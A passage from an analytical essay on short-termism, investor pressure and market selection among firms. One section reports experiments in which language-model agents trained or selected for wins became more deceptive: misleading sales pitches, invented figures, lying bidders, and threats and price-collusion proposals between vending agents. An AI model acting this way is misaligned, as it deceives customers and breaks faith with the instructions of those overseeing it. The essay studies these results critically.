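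These cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. People remember Dye and Robertson because the crash proved them right about technology shares. A manager who trails the market for five years is often just wrong, and hardly anyone writes about the clients who were right to leave him.

### From impatient investors to impatient firms

The pressure on fund managers can spread to the companies they invest in. Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*, argued that betting against a wrong price costs more the longer the price takes to correct, so shares whose value takes longer to become clear can be more mispriced.

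Suppose specialists require an extra 5% a year to bet that a firm is underpriced. They will start buying when its price falls below about 95% of its worth if that worth will become known in one year, but only below about 38% if it will take twenty years. At that price, the firm's manager may lose his job, or another company may buy the firm for far less than it is worth. Managers therefore avoid projects whose value will take decades to become clear.

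That argument requires investors to misprice firms. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers can become short-sighted even when investors value every firm correctly.

In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is due to luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors treat a good year partly as a sign of good years to come. The manager can also raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting back on customer service. Stein calls this borrowing, and investors can't see how much the manager borrows.

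Suppose a firm would earn $100 a year if its manager never borrowed, and the interest rate is 10%. The first dollar he borrows costs $1.10 next year. Each further dollar costs slightly more, because he sacrifices the least valuable investments first, and borrowing $10 costs $12 in total. Investors treat half of any surprise in earnings as lasting. An extra dollar this year therefore makes them expect another 50 cents every year from now on, which adds $5 to the value of the firm. The manager owns the firm and sells 3% of it each year. By Stein's formula, he borrows until

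next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*),

where *r* is the interest rate, *π* is the fraction of his shares that he sells each year, and *α* is the fraction of a surprise that investors treat as lasting. Here this comes to 1.10/0.97 × 1.15, or about $1.30, so he borrows about $10 and turns down hidden investments that would return less than 30%. If he never sold any shares, he wouldn't borrow at all. If he sold 10% a year, he would turn down anything that returned less than 83%.

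If he borrows $10 every year, the firm reports $98, which is $100 plus the new $10 minus the $12 he owes from last year. Investors expect this and add the $2 back when they estimate what the firm could earn, so the borrowing doesn't mislead them. The firm still earns $2 a year less than it would without it.

But he can't gain by stopping. In the first year he still has to give up the $12, so he reports $88. Investors assume that he borrowed $10 as usual, and conclude that the firm would have earned only $90 without borrowing. They lower their forecast for every later year by $5, which reduces the firm's value by $50. He loses $1.50 on the 3% he sells at this price, which is more than the 58 cents he gains by keeping next year's earnings intact. Announcing that he has stopped won't help, because if investors believed such announcements, managers who were still borrowing would make them too.

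This is an incentive effect rather than selection, because all managers in the model borrow and no firm grows at another's expense. An owner who ignored the share price would have higher earnings from the second year on. In this example, luck aside, the share price would also be higher than before by the third year. Selection would occur only if someone used the low price in the first year to buy the firm and replace its manager.

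Direct evidence for the model is hard to get, because the model concerns investments that don't show up in accounts. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. He also describes the American chip-maker Analog Devices, which put $9.7 million into young technology firms in 1984. In 1985, a new accounting rule required it to count those firms' expenses against its own earnings. Its investments in them fell to $4.5 million in 1986, although its in-house research budget kept growing.

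That fits the model, but it's one company. Three years later, Froot, Perold and Stein's *Shareholder Trading Practices And Corporate Investment Horizons* (1992) still called the evidence "circumstantial" and said it didn't show underinvestment itself.

The model also implies that some far-sighted firms face little pressure. If a biotechnology start-up has no product yet, investors can learn almost nothing about its future from this year's earnings, so its managers gain little by inflating them. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke about not worrying about current earnings until those earnings turn positive. The twenty-year firm would face less pressure if investors saw it as a start-up than if it were an established business with steady profits.

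### Paying for what can be counted

Employers can cause a similar problem inside a firm, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. Suppose a shop assistant divides his week between selling, which his employer can measure, and advising customers on what they need, which she can't. If the two are equally tiring and he earns a flat salary, he doesn't mind which he does and splits his time as she asks. But even a small commission on sales would move all his time to selling, because an hour of selling would then earn him more than an hour of advice. If the shop depends on good advice, the employer may do best to pay no commission, even though she can measure sales perfectly.

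So far this is another incentive effect. It becomes selection if she keeps the commission and also dismisses whoever sells least, because an assistant who still gives honest advice will be among the first dismissed.

Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same idea to whole companies, which have to divide their effort between growing and raising the profit on each sale. Investors change which of the two they care about, and companies have a reason to follow them.

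### What changes when the delegate is an obedient AI

An obedient AI earns no commission, so if the shop's owner tells it to spend half its time on advice, it does. This removes Holmström and Milgrom's problem for the work the AI does. Obedient AI may also remove one reason for short-term targets. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that firms that only just meet Wall Street's profit forecasts have slower growth in research spending. But in his model, short-term pressure still raises a firm's value by about 1%, because it disciplines managers whose interests conflict with those of shareholders. Shareholders would gain less from this pressure with an AI that has no such interests.

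Stein's problem disappears only if the AI's principal plans to keep the shares. Stein notes that managers may also borrow to serve shareholders who need to sell, or because the firm must issue new shares to raise money. An AI that faithfully served such shareholders would do the same. In Thakor's model in *Information, Investment Horizon, and Price Reactions*, managers try only to make existing shareholders richer, yet the better firms still choose projects that pay early over more valuable ones that pay late.

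The problem depends on investors not seeing the borrowing, so AI could help by revealing it. Investors would need their own AI and permission for it to inspect the firm's records, because if a manager wants to hide how much he has cut from customer service, the firm's obedient AI will help him.

Obedient AI leaves the problem of withdrawals almost unchanged. A human client can still ask for the money back after three bad years, and the AI will return it. The AI may explain that the bet is now better than ever, but an honest but mistaken AI would say the same. Knowing that the AI is obedient helps the client judge its motives, but not whether it is skilled enough to be right about the bet.

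Clients might learn more about skill if many funds used copies of the same system, because they could look at the copies' combined record. According to Shleifer and Vishny, if clients know a manager's ability, or if all managers are equally able, a loss should make clients expect higher returns in future. The combined record would help most with bets that pay off within a few years.

### Ways to keep the money

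A manager's simplest protection is to use only his own capital, which no client can withdraw, but then his fund can't grow by attracting outside money. Partial protection helps less than one might expect. If the patient manager owned half of his fund and clients withdrew from the other half as before, he would end with $106 million and the rival with $172 million.

A fund can also restrict withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds that lock in their clients' money for one to three years, which protects only bets that pay off within that time. If the patient fund could block the first two withdrawals but not the third, it would still finish behind, with $111 million against $165 million.

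Closed-end funds lock in their capital permanently, because investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else. In 1993 these funds held $20 billion of American stocks, while ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion. Shleifer and Vishny say this is because people don't want to be stuck with a bad manager.

An ordinary company's capital is locked up in the same way. Martinson (2000), in *Tiger predicts hi-tech collapse*, noted that the investor Warren Buffett had also avoided technology shares and fallen behind. But he invested through a company, Berkshire Hathaway. Its shareholders could sell their shares but, unlike Tiger's clients, couldn't make it pay out its capital.

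Firms can do something similar by keeping enough cash that they don't need to issue new shares, or by making hostile takeovers difficult. Long contracts with managers also help. Stein cites work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in which managers have to keep a stake in the firm until their investments show up in earnings. All of these measures also protect bad managers. The economist Michael Jensen, whose view Stein disputes, thought managers who complain about pressure from investors mostly want to be free to spend shareholders' money as they like.

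Reputation is the remaining protection. Shleifer and Vishny expect established funds to lose fewer clients after a bad year than new ones do, so they still have money to invest when the best bargains appear. Reputation didn't save Tiger, which had eighteen years of excellent results before its clients withdrew more than a third of its peak assets in about nineteen months. The twenty-year firm would wait two decades for its first chance to earn such a reputation, and until then it would need capital that nobody can withdraw.

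## Experiments in which people or AI agents compete for measured results

An experiment can run the same contest several times under different rules, whereas nobody can rerun the late 1990s with more patient clients to see whether Tiger would have survived. Researchers have begun to run such experiments with language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), which can cheaply play sellers, customers and voters. In some of these experiments, the competitors change because someone trains or rewards them. Selection occurs only in the others, where the researchers remove the losers and copy the winners.

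### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and likes. In the sales task, a model acting as the seller read an Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. They then trained the seller to produce the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. A second version of the training also taught the seller to predict what each customer had thought. The models competed for votes with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and for likes with social media posts based on news articles.

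Afterwards, simulated audiences compared each trained model's messages with those of its untrained version, so 50% would be a tie. A further model checked the messages for misleading sales claims and for "disinformation", which here means any figure that isn't in the source. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged messages before | Flagged messages after |
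|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives relative changes, which look larger than the absolute ones. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation under the other version of the training. Qwen's gain in vote share in that case was 2.4 points.

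Deception explains little of Llama's success in sales. Its win rate was 5.9 percentage points above an even split, but the share of its pitches that were misleading was only 0.3 points higher. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

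The simulated audience members, some of whom were fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, could react to a text but couldn't look up a claim, return a disappointing product or avoid a seller who had lied to them before. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the reasons why honesty might help a competitor win. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

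The simulation does seem to predict first impressions. When 38 people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they too saw only the text, and the test didn't measure whether misleading claims influenced their choices.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but El and Zou repeated the experiment themselves with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models still won more contests. On average, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

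The researchers had told the models to stay faithful to the facts, but in most cases training made them follow that instruction less well. An obedient AI would have followed the instruction unless its owner withdrew it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training can damage alignment than about what happens once AI is obedient. It also involves no selection among principals, since no seller gained resources it could use to expand.

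### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and timelines, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After one session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When GPT-5 did this, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it to deceive.

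GPT-5 had told at least one falsehood in 94% of sessions even before the revision, so competition made a dishonest bidder somewhat more dishonest. Bidders guided towards honesty also won often, and one model won every contest. They deceived in a smaller share of their turns, but two of them made more false claims in total, so it's unclear how honest they had become.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but each bidder revised its instructions only once and no population of bidders copied the winners. The change towards deception is therefore a response to incentives rather than a result of selection. It also depends on clients who can't check anything and never meet the same bidder again.

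Market rules can limit deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated online sellers under pressure from higher fees, debt or a price war. When the market had both seller reputations and "warrants", a form of guarantee, deception fell to almost nothing under higher fees or debt. The price war partly undermined this protection.

### AI agents that run shops

Pitches and bids end within minutes, but a shopkeeper's decisions about stock and prices affect later results. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first widely used test of this longer kind of work, has an AI agent run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Such an agent might therefore do badly with a long-term goal because it loses track of its work, even if the goal itself is not a disadvantage.

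Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something similar with real customers in *Project Vend* (2025), where an AI shopkeeper ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The AI's instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money anyway, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to The Decoder, better software and more bureaucracy had made the shop profitable by the second phase, in December 2025, but people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal errors.

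The shopkeeper's main fault was being too generous, but agents that compete with each other have shown the opposite fault. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and has to close if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The agents can see one another's prices and email each other. They are told to run the business profitably but are given no instructions about how to behave towards competitors.

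Li, Acquisti and colleagues examined 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs with 13 models, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). They classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, manipulation, a false claim or a proposal to collude. Most of these were false claims. In one proposal to collude, a Claude agent suggested that competitors all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Misaligned emails appeared in every run. The odds that an agent would send one were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock.

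It is unclear whether the instruction to make money caused this, because Li and colleagues had no comparison group with a different instruction. The link with low stock suggests that pressure mattered, but it is only a correlation. Their results also don't show that misconduct increases profits. Models that earned more when they ran a machine alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails in the Arena, so owners who chose among these models by solo profits would probably not spread misconduct.

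The Arena also can't show whether patient strategies earn more. All the agents had the same goal and the same one-year horizon, so none had a reason to build a reputation that would pay off in year five. Newer tests share this limitation. *AutoVend* (2026), which examines how well agents run a vending business at different scales, lists five other tests from 2026 that cover online shops and a supermarket. Such tests mainly measure how much money agents accumulate, so they can be used to compare models but not owners who want different things.

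### How rankings affect finance professionals

Publishing a ranking can also change people's behaviour, even without prizes. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see a ranking or when they competed for prizes. Students responded only to the prizes. In a 2016 draft of the paper, which covered 204 professionals, the rankings were anonymous, and paying people for their rank didn't increase risk-taking any further.

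This is an incentive effect, and the incentive was pride. Selection may have contributed earlier, since people who care about rank might be more likely to enter finance or stay in it. But working in finance might also teach people to care about rank, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Taking more risk is also different from being short-sighted. But if managers who trail their rivals gamble to catch up, some of next year's top-ranked managers will be lucky gamblers. Clients who move their money to the top funds will then reward recklessness, even if each client wants a careful manager.

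### Selecting agents over generations

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) found that selection could make agents more generous. Twelve agents repeatedly chose how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone got richer if everyone gave, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping its resources. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation.

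Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among agents based on GPT-4o. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%. The same survival rule could therefore favour generosity or selfishness, depending on how the other agents behaved. Similarly, in Riechmann's two-firm market, a firm's success depended on how its rival responded.

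The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection, however. The agents knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so cooperation might have spread because of how Claude rewrites strategies, even if generous agents had no advantage in survival.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Twenty agents, all based on the same Claude model, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. They had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a rewritten copy of the instructions from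 one of the five most profitable agents.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent therefore had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. The other market ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or piece of a word, that an agent wrote. Agents there used 309 tokens per answer at first, which cost them 209 units more than they earned and would bankrupt an average agent in the fifth round. A third market removed two agents at random each round, so it had copying and rewriting but no selection. The averages over ten runs of each market were:

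| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy seems to have risen even without selection, perhaps because rewriting tends to make instructions more elaborate, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. The fairest way to measure the effect of selection is therefore to compare each market with the random market in the last round. Compared with that market, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and charges for tokens lowered it by 57.

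Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so when selection in the second market removed the long answers, it also removed most of the correct ones, even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

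Of these experiments, this one most closely matches the claim about the two firms. Selection changed which instructions were common, without the agents rebelling against them, and something valuable disappeared because nobody paid for it. But the market kept paying 100 units for answers that were usually wrong, and real customers would do that only if, like the twenty-year firm's customers, they couldn't check what they were getting. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one simple task, and they selected for low costs, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether selection favours a short horizon.

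### An experiment that varies the horizon

None of these experiments compares principals who look different distances ahead, and few others seem to. One that did could combine Pilgrim and colleagues' method with simulated shops. Suppose 40 shops start with equal capital and use the same model, and each follows one of four instructions:

| | This quarter | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to measure** | Maximise profit this quarter | Maximise the shop's capital in five years |
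| **Hard to measure** | Make customers better off this quarter | Make customers better off in five years |

If the researchers used only the first and last instructions, a difference in growth could come from either the horizon or the kind of goal. In the first version, all shops would also have to reinvest the same fraction of their profits, because shops that pay out more grow more slowly whatever their horizon. The researchers would measure each group's share of the capital over at least ten simulated years. They would need to check that the agents followed their instructions, since otherwise they might be measuring disobedience, as El and Zou partly did.

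To separate the effects of selection from those of incentives, the researchers would keep the instructions fixed in one version and, in another, let owners rewrite them after seeing the accounts. A third version, in which shops close at random, would show how much the shares change by chance. Running several copies of a market is practical. Anthropic's *Project Deal* simultaneously ran four versions of a marketplace in which AI agents traded for employees, and varied the models behind the agents.

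Another comparison would vary who supplies the capital. In one version, the shops would grow only from their own profits. In the other, simulated investors would move some money to the most profitable shops every quarter. The models of patience and of impatient investors suggest that far-sighted shops could win in the first version and lose in the second. The researchers could look for the rate of withdrawal at which the result changes. In the earlier example of two funds, the patient fund finishes behind once clients move more than about 1.6% of its money each year.

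Simulating the customers would be the hardest part. Honest advice can never pay for itself if customers forget how a shop treated them, but it may be very profitable if they remember everything. The researchers would have to base the simulated customers' memory on data from real customers, because otherwise their own assumption about memory could determine which shops win.

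## Company data on selection and long-term firms

Real companies have competed for decades under owners with different time horizons, and many countries keep detailed records of the results. If the claim about the two firms is right, these records should show markets moving resources between firms at a noticeable rate, and away from far-sighted ones. The evidence on the first point is much better, because most firms report their sales but hardly any report how far ahead they plan.

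### Inefficient firms that stay in business

Efficiency varies widely within industries, which suggests that markets don't quickly remove weak firms. The economist Chad Syverson found that in an average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same labour, machinery and materials.

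The gaps have not closed since then. *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), covers 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th percentile in 2021, up from 2.3 times in 1987. When BLS reduces the influence of small plants by giving more weight to plants with more working hours, the rise is steeper, from 2.1 to 2.6 times. Part of the gap exists because some plants have more machinery per worker. The ratio for total factor productivity, which accounts for such differences, rose only from about 1.6 to 1.7.

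Much of the difference in what firms earn per unit of input persists over time, so luck that soon evens out can't explain all of it (Klenow, 2022, *Klenow Misallocation Slides for BREAD*). The differences are larger in poorer countries, where capital and workers more often stay in firms that use them badly. This poor allocation may account for roughly half of the productivity gap between Chinese and American manufacturing in the late 1990s, and about a third of the gap between India and the United States.

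Bad management is one reason firms' performance differs so much. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on practices such as setting targets and dealing with poor performers. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. So markets select for good management, but many badly managed firms stayed in business, especially where they had few competitors or a family had handed control to the eldest son.

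### Efficiency, demand and survival

An inefficient firm can survive if customers will pay more for what it makes. Suppose two brickworks each spend $900 a week. One makes 100 pallets and sells them for $10 each, for a profit of $100. The other makes 80 pallets, but builders prefer its bricks and pay $13 a pallet, so its profit is $140. The second brickworks is less efficient but more profitable, so it is in less danger of closing.

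Most company data record revenue but not prices, so a brickworks that charges more can look more productive than one that makes more bricks from the same inputs. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries with separate data on prices and quantities. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and had underestimated both. In these industries, survival was more closely tied to profitability, which depends on both efficiency and demand, than to efficiency alone.

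New American firms seem to show a different pattern. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative group of independent businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Firms with higher labour productivity were more likely to survive, while profitability made no significant difference. The two results may conflict less than they appear, because labour productivity usually reflects prices as well as physical output, so a firm with loyal customers can score well on it. A start-up's profit in a given year may also be a poor guide to its prospects, since a promising firm may be spending heavily to expand.

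Even productivity explained only a modest part of which new firms closed. About half of all new firms close within five years, so a founder with a twenty-year plan faces a serious risk of failure whatever the plan. But a high failure rate doesn't mean there is strong selection for any particular trait. If the same number of firms closed at random, the mix of traits among the survivors would on average stay the same.

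### Does profit lead to growth?

The profit firm gets ahead by investing this year's profit in next year's capacity. Real firms reinvest their profits much less reliably than the example assumes.

In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Secchi (2010) found that in large samples of Italian and French firms, more efficient firms stay more profitable for years, but growth is only weakly related to either efficiency or profitability. According to the review by Dosi and colleagues, Alex Coad found in 2007 that French manufacturers' profit rates had a small positive effect on their later growth. In a study of Chinese firms, profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth. Among young listed firms in South Korea, more profitable firms grew more slowly.

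These results suggest that the third condition for selection, an effect on growth, often holds only weakly. A profitable firm may stay small because its owner prefers it small, and an unprofitable one can grow with money from investors.

Productivity predicts growth somewhat better. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In a typical industry, productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, depending on the country. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. If a firm raised its output per worker by 10%, its sales grew about 2 percentage points faster that year. The next year, the extra growth mostly disappeared, because higher past productivity lowered growth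 by about as much as higher current productivity raised it. A firm that had long been twice as productive as its rivals therefore grew hardly any faster than they did.

The study also divided each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms improving and the part that came from more productive firms gaining share from less productive ones. Improvement within firms accounted for almost all of the growth. Selection was no stronger in the United States and Britain than in France and Germany, although Dosi and colleagues had expected it to be.

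Still, a trait that explains very little of the variation in yearly growth can matter a great deal over decades. The British firms' yearly growth rates had a standard deviation of around 40 percentage points. Suppose half of these firms were profit firms, growing 9% a year on average, and half were twenty-year firms, growing 5%. This difference would explain only about a quarter of 1% of the variation, because luck matters much more in any one year. But luck averages out over many firms, so the profit firms would still hold about 68% after twenty years, as in the earlier arithmetic.

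The data are therefore evidence against fast, reliable selection, but they can't rule out slow selection that is strong enough to support the claim. Seven years is also a short time to look for it.

### A shift that took thirty years

American retail shows how a small difference in yearly growth can add up. Single-shop firms accounted for half of the sector's sales and employment in 1977 but only a third in 2007, according to *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018). National chains, whose shops were about 35% more productive, replaced them. For this to happen, chains as a group had to grow only about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than single-shop firms, a difference most shopkeepers would probably have missed in one year's accounts.

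The chains won because they were efficient, and building a national distribution network takes years, so short-sightedness hardly explains their success. But their success does show selection on the scale the claim requires. The growth gap was about two percentage points, half the gap in the original arithmetic.

Selection on productivity seems to have weakened elsewhere in the American economy. Since 2000, a firm's productivity has had less influence on whether it hires or survives, even though productivity differences between firms have grown. Among young high-tech firms, the response of employment to productivity fell to about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and to about two thirds across the whole economy. Decker and colleagues think firms now find it harder or more expensive to adjust their workforce, and they estimate that the weaker response has slowed productivity growth.

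*Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found in tax records that firms' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, grow faster as labour productivity rises, up to a point. Beyond that point, growth slows as productivity rises further. If this pattern is general, the firms that are best at turning work into revenue aren't the ones that come to dominate the market.

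Swedish data fit the idea of slow selection better. Kondziella's June 2026 working paper, *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, mainly among older firms and not at all among young ones. Widening permanent differences in productivity can reproduce this pattern in a model, because a lasting advantage takes years to make one firm much bigger than another. Letting expansion become cheaper or barriers to entry rise doesn't reproduce it. This evidence comes from a fitted model rather than direct observation of efficient firms gaining share, but it suggests that studies of young firms or short periods could miss much of the effect.

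### Value, growth and survival

None of these studies measures how far ahead firms look. Other studies do, but they often treat higher value, faster growth and longer survival as one kind of success, when a firm can have any of them without the others. A start-up with a promising drug may be worth a great deal and then disappear when a larger company buys it. A family hotel may survive for two centuries with the same thirty rooms. A company can double in size by overpaying for its competitors and leave its shareholders poorer.

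Growth is the measure most relevant to the claim about the two firms. Value matters too, but only if a firm uses its high share price to raise money cheaply and expand.

### McKinsey's index of corporate horizons

The most widely quoted figures come from *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism* (2017), a study of 615 large and medium-sized listed American companies by the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. From 2001 to 2014, revenue at the companies it classed as long-term grew 47% more in total than at the others, and earnings grew 36% more. The long-term companies also added an average of nearly 12,000 more jobs each from 2001 to 2015. If longer horizons caused these differences, selection would strongly favour far-sighted firms.

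But McKinsey couldn't observe companies' time horizons directly, so it inferred them from their accounts. A company looked long-term if, compared with others in its industry, it invested a lot, its earnings were backed by cash, and it didn't repeatedly beat its quarterly earnings targets by just a cent or two. The index also treated profits growing faster than revenue as a sign of short-termism, since a company can temporarily raise its profit margin by cutting useful spending.

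Successful companies tend to pass these tests whatever their managers are thinking. A firm with a popular new product has good reasons to build factories, and it can meet its targets without moving earnings from one quarter to another. Because the index compares profit growth with revenue growth, rapid revenue growth can also directly improve a company's score.

An example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose that firms' horizons have no effect on their growth. Half of all firms happen to have products in growing demand, and their revenue rises 8% a year, while the other half grow 4%. If all firms start at the same size, and the index classes 80% of the faster-growing firms and 20% of the slower-growing ones as long-term, then after thirteen years the average "long-term" firm will have about a third more revenue than the average firm in the other group.

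The index may still partly measure how far ahead firms look, since firms that look ahead probably invest more. But we can't use the growth gap to estimate how much a longer horizon helps.

### Votes, listings and vesting dates

A better test would assign time horizons to firms at random. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, approximated this using close shareholder votes. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies where such a proposal wins 50.5% of the vote should be very similar to those where it wins 49.5%, because a few votes either way are mostly a matter of chance, whereas companies where it wins 90% probably differ in many ways from those where it wins 10%.

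Companies where the proposal narrowly passed became more valuable than those where it narrowly failed, and their operating performance later improved. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers. This is the best evidence here that a longer horizon can benefit a company financially.

Flammer and Bansal's result applies to companies where shareholders were almost evenly divided on the proposals, and where managers had probably been unusually short-sighted. The proposals also changed what managers earned without giving them a new goal. The result therefore concerns the effect of incentives, and it covers value and performance rather than share of the economy. But if the twenty-year firm's rivals are all as short-sighted as these companies were, it may have more profitable investments to choose from than they do.

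Other research also finds that short-term pressure changes how firms invest. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The listed firms invested less and responded less when investment opportunities improved. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if managers were protecting the share price.

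But firms choose whether to list, so the two groups may differ in ways the comparison misses. The kind of investment also matters. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues used American tax returns and found that listed firms invested more in research than comparable private ones. Research usually takes longer to pay off than a new building, so this finding is hard to explain if the stock market makes firms short-sighted in general.

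In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen looked within listed firms instead. Chief executives often receive shares that they can't sell until the shares "vest" on a set date. Boards usually fix these dates years in advance, so they are unlikely to reflect how good the firm's investment opportunities are in that quarter. Growth in research and capital spending was lower in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested, as Stein's model predicts for managers who are about to sell shares.

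In Terry's model, pressure to meet earnings targets makes individual firms slightly more valuable, but it also leads them to cut research that would have benefited other firms. These cuts slow economic growth and leave society worse off, even though no short-sighted firm gains at the expense of a far-sighted one.

Apart from Flammer and Bansal, these studies measure investment, and none of them follows firms long enough to show which kind of firm ends up with more resources. If listed firms give up profitable projects, private firms should eventually gain on them, unless being listed gives them cheaper capital that makes up for the lost profits.

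### Families and foundations as owners

Owners who expect to pass a firm on to their children have a reason to plan for the long term, and they are also safe from hostile takeovers. Nick Wilson, Mike Wright and Louise Scholes studied British private companies in *Family Business Survival and the Role of Boards* (2013) and found that family firms were less likely to fail than others.

But inheritance can hurt a firm, because the founder's child may not be the best person to run it. Firms that choose an heir may already have been doing well or badly, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Inside the Family Firm* (2007) by using Danish data on the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Families were more likely to keep the job when that child was a boy, and a child's sex is unrelated to how well the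 company is performing. They found that appointing a family member reduced the firm's return on assets by at least four percentage points compared with appointing an outsider.

If a firm earned 10% on its assets and reinvested all of it, a drop that large would cut its growth to 6%. Yet families continue to appoint their children, and many of the firms survive. The owners may accept lower returns because they value family control for its own sake, as the giver in the earlier example valued its customers. A firm will also grow more slowly if the family refuses to issue new shares for fear of losing control. A firm can therefore survive for a long time while its share of the economy shrinks.

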